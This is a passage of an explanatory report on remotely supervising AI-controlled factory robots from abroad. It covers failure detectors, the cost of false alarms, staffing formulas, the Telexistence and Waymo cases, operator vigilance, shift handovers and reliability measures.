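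The team tested three industrial tasks on real robots: plugging in a cable on an electric stove, screwing together a vehicle's battery housing, and polishing aluminium castings. They staged faults such as a crooked plug, a missing screw and a blocked hole. For plugs and screws, the detector's AUROC was above 0.96. This is the probability that a faulty sample gets a higher alarm score than a normal one, so random guessing would give 0.5. In polishing, where the staged faults included the wrong sandpaper and a part displaced by less than 3 cm, the detector reliably found only the severe ones. It measures forces, so faults that barely change them are hard to detect.

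Timing is a simpler signal, but it works best on predictable robots. The screwing robot followed a fixed program and its runs hardly varied from 17 seconds, so a timer would detect a delay. The plugging robot used a learned model, and its 43-second runs varied much more. Timers will probably become less useful when a manufacturer replaces fixed programs with AI.

### The model's own uncertainty

If a robot foundation model runs station 9, low confidence in its own choices seems like an obvious warning signal. Some of these models, including OpenVLA, choose each movement from a list of options and give every option a probability, much as a language model chooses a word. When the probability is spread over many options, the model is uncertain.

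This is almost useless for predicting failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested four such measures on OpenVLA in simulation and found balanced accuracies between 49% and 53%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so a coin toss scores 50%.

Another way to measure uncertainty is to have the model propose several movements for the same situation and see how much they differ. With ten proposals at each step, these methods reached 55% to 67% on the same model. They also multiply the computing the robot needs, which makes them hard to run live.

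A likely reason for the poor results is that the model can assign high confidence to its next movement but be wrong about the result. For example, it may propose the same firm push ten times for a crooked connector.

### Separate failure detectors

A separate detector does better. *SAFE* (2025) introduced one that, as the robot works, converts the robot model's internal signals into a single score for the likelihood of failure. The detector learns from both successful and failed runs, and the robot can respond to a high score by stopping, backing up or asking for help.

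*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no data from failed runs. It raises an alarm when the model's internal signals look unlike those from its training data, or when the robot keeps changing its plan. The model plans a series of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the model then plans again. In a healthy run, the new plan mostly agrees with the unused part of the old one.

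The detector was tested on a real arm with two robot foundation models, π0.5 and X-VLA. In the table, "missed" is the share of failed runs with no alarm, and "false alarms" is the share of successful runs with an alarm.

| Task | π0.5: missed | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: missed | X-VLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% | 14% | 48% | 0% |
| Putting cubes in a drawer | 31% | 33% | 4% | 7% |
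| Toy kitchen | 11% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Stacking T-shaped parts | 34% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Loading a toy mixer | 67% | 0% | 8% | 17% |

The table leaves out a sixth task, stacking cups, because the published figures for the two models are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.

The zero false-alarm rates are weaker evidence than they look. In the mixer task with π0.5, only about 31 successful runs were left for testing, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 9% could still raise no alarm in 31 runs. Seligmann and colleagues also set the alarm threshold from just 20 successful runs, and they warn that one unusual run can push the threshold too high and cause the detector to miss failures. Many of the failures came from deliberately unfamiliar arrangements of objects, so results may differ at a settled production station.

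Park and colleagues report better figures for their own detector, which learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. On a real arm, its balanced accuracy was between 91% and 97%, so its missed-failure and false-alarm rates add up to between 6 and 17 percentage points. A version of SAFE did slightly better on familiar cube-handling tasks, at 99%, but fell to 80% on new ones. A manufacturer therefore can't assume a detector will keep its accuracy when the product changes.

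### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate detector can still do more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. They saved the robot's state at many points in a run and ran 128,340 replays from those points. In some replays the robot continued, and in others it first tried a scripted recovery. They used records of ordinary runs to calculate the effect of a third response, stopping and restarting the task.

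One of their monitors raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. With one robot model it caught 87.9% of failures and interrupted 7.25% of successful runs. Whether that is good enough depends on a simple balance:

*Affordable false-alarm rate = failures per success × average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm*

The simulated robot failed in 13.7% of runs, or 0.159 times for each success. The alarm usually came more than halfway through the allotted time, so it saved the equivalent of only 0.079 resets per failure. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start a good run again. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but its actual rate was seven times that. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% across the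 two robot models tested.

Failures are much rarer on the example line, so the acceptable false-alarm rate is lower. At one intervention per 1,000 station operations and the same costs, a detector that catches every failure could have a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, or roughly one false alarm an hour across all 20 stations. A detector with a 2% rate would raise 124 false alarms an hour alongside at most 6.2 real ones, and a supervisor would soon start dismissing its alarms.

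The calculation leaves out damage, which can justify many more false alarms. A bent pin that reaches a customer costs far more than a reset. Every simulated failure also involved the robot running out of time, and a jam that trips a force limit is easier to recognise. Still, the result is a good reason to make the first response to an alarm less disruptive than a reset. Scripted recovery reduced the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13 compared with resetting, but in the main tests it still wasn't clearly better than ignoring them.

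Sensitive detectors make the most sense when failures are common. In a simulated condition where 34% of runs failed, a SAFE-style detector reduced costs. The comparable period in a factory is the first days of a new product or robot model. The manufacturer can raise the alarm threshold once failures become less common, but it needs to check the actual false-alarm rate when it does, because a SAFE-style detector that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 26.5% on new tasks.

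### Turning 20 alarms into one request

At 2:14 a.m. in Houston, a connector jams at station 9. When the force passes 60 N, the arm backs off to a clear position and tries again, but the second attempt fails the same way. The stoppage spreads along the line in both directions and reaches station 20 after about two minutes. If every station sent its own alarm, this one jam would produce 20 alarms in Penang.

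The software can use the order of the stations to group alarms caused by a jam. Stations after the jam should report that they are waiting for parts, and stations before it should report that they are blocked. If those alarms appear in the expected order, the jam probably caused them. The software also attaches the recent control-chart signal from station 9, which may explain the jam. An overheating motor at station 14 doesn't fit the pattern and needs its own request, which grouping by time alone would miss.

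The supervisor then receives one request, which reports that the line has stopped and gives the station, the two failed attempts and the arm's current position. It also lists the possible responses: try a new connector, divert the unit to the holding lane, or send someone to the station. If nobody in Penang accepts the request within, say, 30 seconds, it should go to a second supervisor and then to a phone in Houston.

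### The evidence and the agents that gather it

A useful display for this fault would show a video clip of the jam beside one of a normal insertion, with the force curve under each. It would also show the control chart for the past hour and any recent changes, such as a new batch of connectors. Force readings use far less data than video, so they can get through when the link is poor.

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a display of this kind built for bolting. It shows the operator a moving 3D model of the robot, video from a camera on the arm, and live graphs of force and torque. The operator can also rehearse a movement on the model before sending it to the robot. Grubert and colleagues would add whether the robot's plan is still valid, how uncertain its sensing is, which approvals are pending and who has control.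 The last two matter on the example line because people in both Houston and Penang can give instructions.

AI agents can assemble much of this evidence. NVIDIA describes one that takes a single alarm, looks up the machine's history, its repair instructions and similar past cases, and runs specialist checks on the sensor data. It then gives the operator an observation, a probable cause, a remedy and a recommended action.

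NVIDIA (2026) set out a larger team of agents in November, in a fuller account of its factory-manager design. Its worked example is a line that places components on circuit boards:

- The factory manager agent interprets the task, keeps a memory of it and assigns the work.
- When the line's optical inspection flags a board, a visual inspection agent examines it a second time.
- A fleet management agent arranges for a robot to take the board to rework. NVIDIA demonstrated this part with simulated robots.
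- A root-cause agent analyses machine data over time and produces a report with evidence and a recommended correction.

In this example the agents cause a board to move but only recommend the correction to the process. The design leaves it to the developers who install the system to define which decisions need an operator's review, and a separate software layer enforces what each agent may access. On the example line, agents could read all the data but would need the supervisor's approval for the same decisions as any other software.

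This is a vendor's design, and a worked example can't show how often the diagnoses are right. The account names only one factory, Siemens's electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany, where agents simulate ways to fit in rush orders. NVIDIA says this planning can save up to 20% of costs, but that figure doesn't measure how well agents find faults.

A wrong diagnosis may also be worse than none if it is fluent enough that the supervisor stops looking. At station 9, an agent might blame the new batch of connectors, because the batch changed an hour ago and similar cases in its records had that cause. The video would show that the connectors are crooked before they touch the socket. The display should therefore show the video and force curves first, with the agent's explanation below them.

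### How expertise affects the decision to step in

The supervisor still has to decide whether to act or give the machine more time. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) examines how that decision varies with experience. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at two Australian research institutions: 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five with a lot of experience. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for it to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could compare their timing directly.

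Novices intervened earliest, usually after an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced participants gave it longer to recover by itself. The researchers continued the simulation from each intervention to measure how much more tunnel the robot explored. It explored more after help from intermediate and experienced participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot explored more without help.

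Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediate ones at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered. All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred being asked to having to notice the problem themselves.

The evidence is weak for a factory. The experienced group had only five people, and the statistical tests treat 108 interventions as independent although each person made four, so the differences are less certain than they appear. Waiting also does much less harm in a tunnel than on a production line, where a supervisor who gives station 9 another 20 seconds to recover loses nearly two units.

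Given the study's findings, it is risky to rely on each supervisor's instinct about when to step in. The example line avoids some of that risk by using a software rule that allows one retry before requesting help. New supervisors could practise on recorded faults, where the trainer knows whether the robot would have recovered.

### The instruction, the check and the record

The supervisor sees that the connector is crooked and tells the robot to discard it and take a new one. In Pagliara and colleagues' system, the operator confirms the result of every step before the next begins and can take manual control of the arm after a fault. They tested this on pipe joints, with faults that included a broken bolt driver. Confirming every step would be far too slow in normal production, but it suits a recovery like replacing the crooked connector.

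To confirm that the repair worked, the supervisor needs to see a normal force curve and, ideally, an electrical test of the connection. A message that the robot has received the instruction isn't enough. The new connector goes in at station 9, and the line restarts.

The pad is still worn, though, so the next jam may be minutes away. The supervisor asks someone in Houston to replace it and keeps the request open until the control chart has stayed normal for ten averages after the replacement, which takes nearly ten minutes. If the average force is still 42 N, there is a 28% chance that five averages in a row will fall within the limits, but only an 8% chance that ten will.

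The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the event. It includes the video and sensor data from before the alarm, so the plant must always keep the last minute or so of data. It also includes the software versions, what the supervisor's screen showed, the instruction, who gave it and the result. All the clocks should use one time zone, because 2:14 a.m. in Houston is mid-afternoon in Penang. Tulip, a factory-software company, sells a system that combines such data into a synchronised record for teams to replay.

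False alarms belong in the record as well. Without them, nobody can calculate the detector's false-alarm rate or tell whether a new threshold has improved it. Recorded failures are also useful for training detectors like SAFE.

### What the supervisor can't hear or smell

A technician standing near station 9 might have noticed the worn pad before the wear showed on any chart. People on a factory floor notice a lot without looking for it, while a supervisor abroad receives only what someone has arranged to send.

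| What a person on the floor notices | What it may mean | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A new whine or rattle | Worn bearing, loose screw | Microphone at the station, compared with normal recordings |
| A smell of hot plastic | Overheating motor or cable | Temperature sensors, thermal camera, motor-current readings |
| A shudder through the floor | Loose mounting, robot braking too hard | Vibration sensor on the robot's base |
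| A remark that the new connectors feel stiff | Changed batch of parts | Shift log, handover call, batch numbers on the control chart |

Grambow and colleagues mention earlier robot research that added sound to force and position data, and report that extra kinds of sensor generally improve detection. But video-call software often removes steady background noise, such as the sound of a failing bearing, to make speech clearer, so the microphones on the example line need an unfiltered channel.

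Talk is the hardest of the four to replace. Someone who would mention stiff connectors to a colleague at the next station may not think they are worth a call to Malaysia. A button that sends a photo and a short voice note to Penang makes reporting easier, as does a regular handover call between people who know each other.

These substitutes also cover only cues that somebody thought of in advance. A person walking past can notice a puddle, a missing label or a bin in the wrong place. Once a shift, someone in Houston should walk the length of the line and tell the team in Penang what looks, sounds or smells different from yesterday.

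### Requests from machines and checks by people

Remote supervision is economical when machines request help, because the supervisor can leave a station alone until it does. But if a detector misses a fault, the station sends no request, and the tests on real robots show that this can happen often.

The supervisor can find some of those faults by checking the line without waiting for an alert. Watching a 30-second clip from each of the 20 stations takes ten minutes, which might be reasonable once an hour, depending on the rest of the workload. A visible fault that starts at a random time and persists would then go unnoticed for half an hour on average, or 155 units of production. Hourly checks are therefore too slow to be the main defence, but they are much better than learning about the fault from a customer.

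Random clips often miss intermittent faults. If one unit in 50 goes in crooked, a 30-second clip showing two or three units has only about a 5% chance of including a crooked one. The supervisor can improve those odds by choosing some clips from units that passed with scores close to the alarm threshold. The rest should stay random, because a fault the detector can't recognise may get an ordinary score.

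A lack of alarms can also mean that a sensor has failed. To check for this, someone in Houston can load a deliberately crooked connector at station 9 at the start of each shift and wait for Penang to confirm that the request for help arrived.

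## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

The number of stations one person in Penang can supervise depends on how often the stations need help and how long the help takes. It also depends on whether that person is still paying attention when something goes wrong, which is much harder to calculate.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without their performance falling. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers developed a simple way to estimate it in the early 2000s. If a machine runs unattended for N minutes and then needs I minutes of help, it occupies the supervisor for I minutes out of every N + I. The estimate follows directly:

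*Fan-out = (N + I) ÷ I = N/I + 1*

A supervisor who spends 3 minutes helping a robot that then runs for 27 minutes can look after ten such robots.

Each station on the example line performs 310 operations an hour. If 99.9% of them succeed, a station fails about once every 194 minutes. If each intervention takes three minutes, one person could in theory supervise about 65 stations, or slightly more than three lines. The table gives the results for three assumed success rates. Robots running foundation models often do much worse in tests.

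| Task success | Interventions per hour, 20 stations | Supervisor time needed | Fan-out, in stations | Units per hour if every failure stops the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 62 | 3.1 people | 7 | 76 |
| 99.9% | 6.2 | 31% of one person | 65 | 237 |
| 99.99% | 0.62 | 3% of one person | 646 | 301 |

At 99%, remote supervision makes little economic sense because the 20-station line needs at least four people on duty, whereas at 99.9% one person can supervise it with time to spare. Covering one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so covering four positions would take about 17 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

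The staffing figures are for a line that sets each failed unit aside and keeps running. The last column shows the effect if every failure instead stops all 20 stations for three minutes. At 99% success, the line would then be stopped for 186 minutes for every hour it ran. Hiring more supervisors wouldn't help, because they would have nothing to fix at the other 19 stations while the line was stopped. Reducing the downtime would require fewer failures, faster interventions or more space between stations.

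### Switching and waiting

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the supervisor switches instantly between machines and that no two machines need help at once.

If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to work out what has happened at a new station, each intervention takes three and a half minutes. For one line at 99.9%, this raises the workload from 31% to 36% of the supervisor's time. For three lines, the workload rises from 93% to 108%, so the queue grows all day.

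Waiting is a problem even without the extra 30 seconds, because failures happen at random times. If each takes exactly three minutes to fix, a request waits 40 seconds on average when the supervisor has one line. The average wait is about two and a half minutes with two lines and 20 minutes with three, even though the supervisor of three lines is still free for 7% of the hour.

Cummings and Mitchell added these delays to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using data from a drone simulation. The estimated number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. The largest delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. Cuts of that size would reduce the 65 stations to between 21 and 42. The figures for assembly robots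 may differ, but a manufacturer planning to give one person three lines should expect that person to manage one or two.

Teleoperation lowers fan-out further, because the delay between Houston and Penang can double the time each movement takes.

### When all 20 stations fail together

The averages also assume that failures are independent. If all 20 stations fail at once, for instance after a faulty software update, one person needs an hour to clear them. The last station waits 57 minutes for attention, and the line loses up to 310 units.

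At 99.99% success, that hour creates as much work as the line normally generates in 32 hours. A company that staffs for the average will therefore be badly short of people in an hour like that. Clearing 20 stations in ten minutes takes seven people.

Sharing supervisors among several lines helps with random failures, which rarely coincide, but not with a fault the lines share. If ten lines run the same robot model and it fails everywhere, 200 stations need help, which is ten hours of work for one person. The remote operations centre needs a list of people it can call in, and a way to fix the shared cause once instead of station by station.

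### The shop robots supervised from Manila

The best-documented case of one person supervising many AI-run robots in another country is in retail, not manufacturing. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of convenience stores. Its partner Astro Robotics employs the people in Manila who supervise them. Telexistence said in 2021 that AI normally controls the robot and a person takes over through the internet when restocking fails.

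The most widely quoted figures come from an October 2025 report by the news site Rest of World. According to the extract in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, about 60 workers monitored robots in more than 300 shops around the clock. When a robot dropped a can, a worker put on a virtual-reality headset and used joysticks to recover it. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, citing the same report, adds that each worker manages up to 50 robots at once, the robots falter about 4% of the time, and the workers earn $250 to $315 a month, about the same as a call-centre agent.

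The 4% is a share of restocking tasks, not of time. If it were a share of time, two of the 50 robots would need help at any given moment, and one person can steer only one at a time. Telexistence's chief executive gave a fuller breakdown in The Worldfolio's *Telexistence* (2024). The robots had restocked more than seven million items, doing 96% of the work without help. Operators in the Philippines completed another 2.9%, and 1.1% remained undone.

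The breakdown also shows that remote help often fails. Operators completed just under three-quarters of the tasks that the robots couldn't finish, although Telexistence had said that remote control would let it complete all of them. At a similar rate, somebody in Houston would have to handle about one in four interventions on the example line.

Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which also draws on the Rest of World report, puts the workload at about 50 interventions in an eight-hour shift, each lasting up to five minutes. The interventions therefore take at most 250 minutes of a 480-minute shift, and about 1% of the 50 robots' combined time. At this rate, one person could supervise 96 robots according to the fan-out formula, so the stated maximum of 50 leaves time for switching and waiting.

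The typical number of robots per worker is probably well below 50. If the 60 workers work 40-hour weeks and provide cover around the clock, about 14 are on duty at a time, or one for every 21 robots. Some may also be doing other work, such as steering robots to produce training data.

It isn't clear what counts as one task. Fifty interventions at a 4% rate imply 1,250 tasks a shift, or 75 a day for each robot. NVIDIA, which supplies the robots' computers, reported Telexistence's estimate that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. Either one task covers several drinks or most shops are much quieter. NVIDIA also reported in 2022, as the rollout to 300 shops began, that the AI restocked drinks automatically more than 98% of the time, compared with 96% in actual service. A manufacturer comparing suppliers should ask what each percentage measures and where it comes from.

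The operation seems to have lasted and grown. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) described a pilot that had just over 30 employees and problems with its internet connection. An Astro Robotics advertisement from the same year, *VR Operator*, sought people to work eight-hour shifts in an office and listed call-centre experience among the qualifications. Telexistence still has people demonstrate tasks to train its newer robots, according to AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*. If the training works, the robots will need less help and each person will be able to supervise more of them.

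The case shows that a company can supervise hundreds of robots from about 3,000 km away, but a robot's mistakes usually do little harm in a shop. A dropped can delays one shelf and stops nothing else. Warehouses are closer to manufacturing. Microsoft's *Telexistence Deploys AI and Remote-Controlled Robots in 300 Convenience Stores, Utilizing Azure* (2025) reports that Telexistence began a phased introduction in a logistics centre in July 2024, and ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* names several warehouse-robot companies that offer remote human help. Neither source gives the number of robots per person.

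### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis offer another comparison, with much higher stakes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each agent actually supports fewer cars than that because some are always parked. The agents answer questions from the cars, such as how to get past an obstruction, and do not watch them continuously. Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if agents were busy every minute, they could spend at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average.

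The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 43 cars per agent leaves the agents overloaded or bored.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Boredom is a serious problem, because a machine that rarely fails is harder to supervise well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the hardest cases to the operator. The operator also has to check a system that the company installed because it does the job better than a person, and the skills needed to take over fade from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment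 in operator training.

Raising the success rate on the example line from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts interventions in a 12-hour shift from about 74 to seven, so the supervisor gets less than a tenth of the practice. The remaining faults are likely to be harder than average, because software retries and better models will have dealt with the easy ones. If they take ten minutes each instead of three, fan-out rises from 65 to about 195 stations, rather than the 646 it would reach at three minutes per fault.

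### Losing attention

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, once a second. Twelve times every half hour it made a double step, which they had to report by pressing a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The rate then rose only slightly, to 28% by the end of two hours.

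Later experiments mostly show that performance declines, but researchers disagree about why. A meta-analysis of 42 studies by See, Howe and colleagues (1995) found that people become worse at telling signals from non-signals, by an amount that depends on the type of task. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) replied that much of this apparent loss may be a statistical artefact, because people who make almost no false alarms leave too little data to measure it. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of three separate changes: poorer discrimination, more reluctance to report a signal, and moments when people weren't attending at all.

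The distinction affects the remedy. A supervisor who has become reluctant to report may need only a reminder of the consequences of missing a fault, but one whose attention has lapsed needs a break. Hancock (2013) objected more fundamentally that researchers create the decline by giving people pointless displays they can't control. A supervisor in Penang has more varied work than Mackworth's volunteers had, so Mackworth's percentages don't apply directly.

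People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked participants to look for tools among other objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor who reviews images of doubtful units has a similar task.

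Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty keypresses people regretted at once. But Wolfe's group still found a large effect in later experiments that allowed corrections. An undo button is easy enough to add anyway, and the holding lane on the example line makes one possible.

### Trusting the machine too much

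Over-trust, which researchers often call complacency, means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

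The last result suggests that over-trust comes partly from competing work. A supervisor dealing with a jam at station 9 has a good reason to assume that station 14 is fine. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that such a person may not be complacent, because the best way to divide attention is to look rarely at things that rarely fail, and anyone who does so will sometimes miss a failure. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, likewise list whether an operator expects to see something happen among the factors that affect where the operator looks, along with how conspicuous it is, how valuable it is to look and how much effort looking takes. They tracked people's eyes as they watched two robots on one screen and found that gaze patterns differed between individuals.

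Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators. Trained crews with good displays may avoid the problem, or the simulator studies may have had too few participants and too many other influences to detect it. Anyone planning a new remote operations centre staffed by people with a year's experience should probably assume that the trade-off applies.

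### Taking over after passive watching

Most of the evidence on taking over from automation comes from drivers of automated cars. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies and found that drivers took back control after 2.7 seconds on average. They were slower when they had been looking at a phone and faster when they had already practised a takeover.

Drivers take much longer to regain good control than to grab the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. On the example line, three or four units would pass in a similar time. The comparison is loose, because a car keeps moving during a takeover, while a robot can be stopped. A remote supervisor should therefore bring the station to a safe hold before working out the problem.

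People who answer requests without having watched the machine start with even less context. The Markey report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The report doesn't establish why the agent was wrong, but the case shows a person's quick answer can make things worse.

Unused skills also fade, some more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Remote supervisors may likewise remember how to move a robot arm long after they have lost the ability to diagnose a crooked connector.

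A study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel suggests that the loss can be quick (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

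### Breaks and rotation

Attention fades within about half an hour, so supervisors shouldn't watch live video for longer than that without a change, preferably a rest. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest Is Best*, interrupted a vigilance task with either a rest or another task, and performance recovered most after the rest. Moving someone from watching one production line to watching another is therefore a poor substitute for a break.

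Rotating between watching, answering requests and reviewing records is still worthwhile because it keeps several skills in use. It is hard to arrange with only one supervisor on duty, since a second person must cover the requests. The Manila operators have another reason for breaks, as a machine-learning professor quoted by Holistic News warned that repeatedly putting on a headset and being cut off from one's surroundings is exhausting and could cause accidents.

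### Practice faults

Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats regularly and learn at once whether they missed one. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found support for this idea in the laboratory, where short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, reduced misses in the periods that followed, when targets were rare.

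Practice also helps reduce over-trust. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not always thoroughly enough.

The supervisor of the example line could receive one recorded fault an hour as practice. At 99.99% success, this would raise the workload from 3% to 8%, which is manageable. The software must withdraw the practice fault as soon as a real request arrives, and must never let an instruction meant for a recording reach a live robot. Supervisors also need longer exercises in diagnosis, because spotting a fault in a picture is only the first part of the job.

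### Choosing the span

Giving each person fewer machines shortens queues and leaves more time to check quiet stations, but it can also leave the supervisor with almost nothing to do. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with a task every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted for almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were still distracted for more than a third of the time, and the second best did well by periodically switching attention back to the screen.

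At 99.9% success, one example line produces a request about every ten minutes, so one line per person is sensible. At 99.99%, requests come 97 minutes apart. Supervising five lines would reduce the gap to 19 minutes and still take only 15% of one person's time. But a fault shared by all five lines would leave 100 stations waiting for that person, so one person can safely supervise five lines only if several colleagues can join within minutes.

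The right span also changes over time. A new product or robot model may temporarily take a line from 99.99% back to 99%, which raises the staffing it needs from a small fraction of one person's time to more than three people. The centre should therefore set the span from the intervention rate over the past few days, and reduce it before a planned change so that a queue doesn't form.

### Handovers between time zones

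Supervisors in Penang can cover Houston's night during their own daytime. This is an advantage because the risk of accidents and injuries is about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, according to a review of shift-work studies by Folkard and Tucker (2003). But a line that runs 24 hours a day still needs somebody for the other 12 hours. The company can use a night shift in Penang, as GlobalFoundries does, or hand supervision to people working by day in the Americas. The second arrangement avoids night work but requires two handovers a day between people who may never have met.

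A poor handover can be disastrous. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, a night crew partly filled a processing unit. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a one-line log entry gave the day crew little idea of what the night crew had done. The day crew added more liquid, and a tower overflowed.

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard handover, called I-PASS, for junior doctors in nine hospitals. The outgoing doctor said how ill each patient was, summarised the case, listed the outstanding actions and explained what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeated the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers did not take significantly longer. The study had no control group, so other improvements may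 have contributed.

A similar handover for the example line would start with the stations that are stopped or behaving oddly, such as station 9 if its gripper pad is still waiting for replacement. It would then cover every temporary change, including altered settings, raised alarm thresholds and switched-off cameras, because the next supervisor will otherwise take them for normal. The outgoing supervisor would add what to expect, such as a new batch of connectors at noon. The incoming supervisor would repeat back the open items and formally accept control. Until then the outgoing supervisor stays responsible, and the software should accept commands from only one of them at a time.

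The handover should also avoid the plant's own shift change, so that at least one side always knows what happened in the past few hours. If the supervisors in Penang hand over at 8 p.m., it is 6 a.m. in Houston in winter, an hour before a 7 a.m. shift change there. In March the clocks go forward in Texas but not in Malaysia, and the two handovers coincide until November unless somebody moves one of them.

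## Proving reliability and product quality before and after handover

Before Penang takes over the example line, the manufacturer has to show that the line runs well enough without anyone standing beside it. A single percentage isn't enough, because a line can do well on one measure of reliability and badly on another.

### Five measures

Task success is the share of operations that achieve their purpose, such as seating a connector fully in its socket. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per 1,000 operations or per hour. Uptime is the share of scheduled time in which the line can run. First-pass yield is the share of units that are made correctly without rework. The escape rate is the share of units that pass inspection but are defective.

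Suppose the robot at station 9 seats every connector but bends a pin on one unit in 50. The line never stops and nobody has to intervene, so uptime and the intervention rate look perfect, but first-pass yield can't exceed 98%. If the inspection camera can't detect the bent pins, the recorded yield looks perfect too, and customers find the defects. A robot that stops for help whenever a connector looks slightly crooked needs many interventions and has poor uptime, but hardly any of its defects reach customers.

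Task success rates can also overstate performance when they include retries. A robot that seats a connector on its third attempt has succeeded, but it may have taken 30 seconds when the next unit was due in 11.6 seconds.

A trial at Siemens's electronics plant in Erlangen shows how different measures of reliability can give different impressions. According to Siemens, a wheeled robot from the company Humanoid took plastic bins from a stack and carried them to a conveyor for human operators. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid, Siemens complete proof of concept to test humanoid robots* reports an uptime of more than eight hours, but the target for continuous autonomous operation was only 30 minutes. The uptime figure therefore doesn't show that the robot worked a full shift independently. It also doesn't show how much of a shift the robot lost, because it is a length of time and not a percentage. The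 companies reported success rates only as above 90%. At 60 bins an hour, a 90% rate would mean six failures an hour.

Combining the measures into one number hides such differences. In October 2026, AgiBot (2026) proposed the Worken, a unit of productive robot work. *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken* (温, 2026) gives the formula as the number of active robots multiplied by their hours of autonomous work and a production efficiency ratio. Ten robots at half efficiency therefore score the same as five at full efficiency. The Worken is a better measure than the number of robots shipped, but unless the ratio deducts defective units, a robot that works quickly but bends pins will score well.

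### How errors add up over 20 stations

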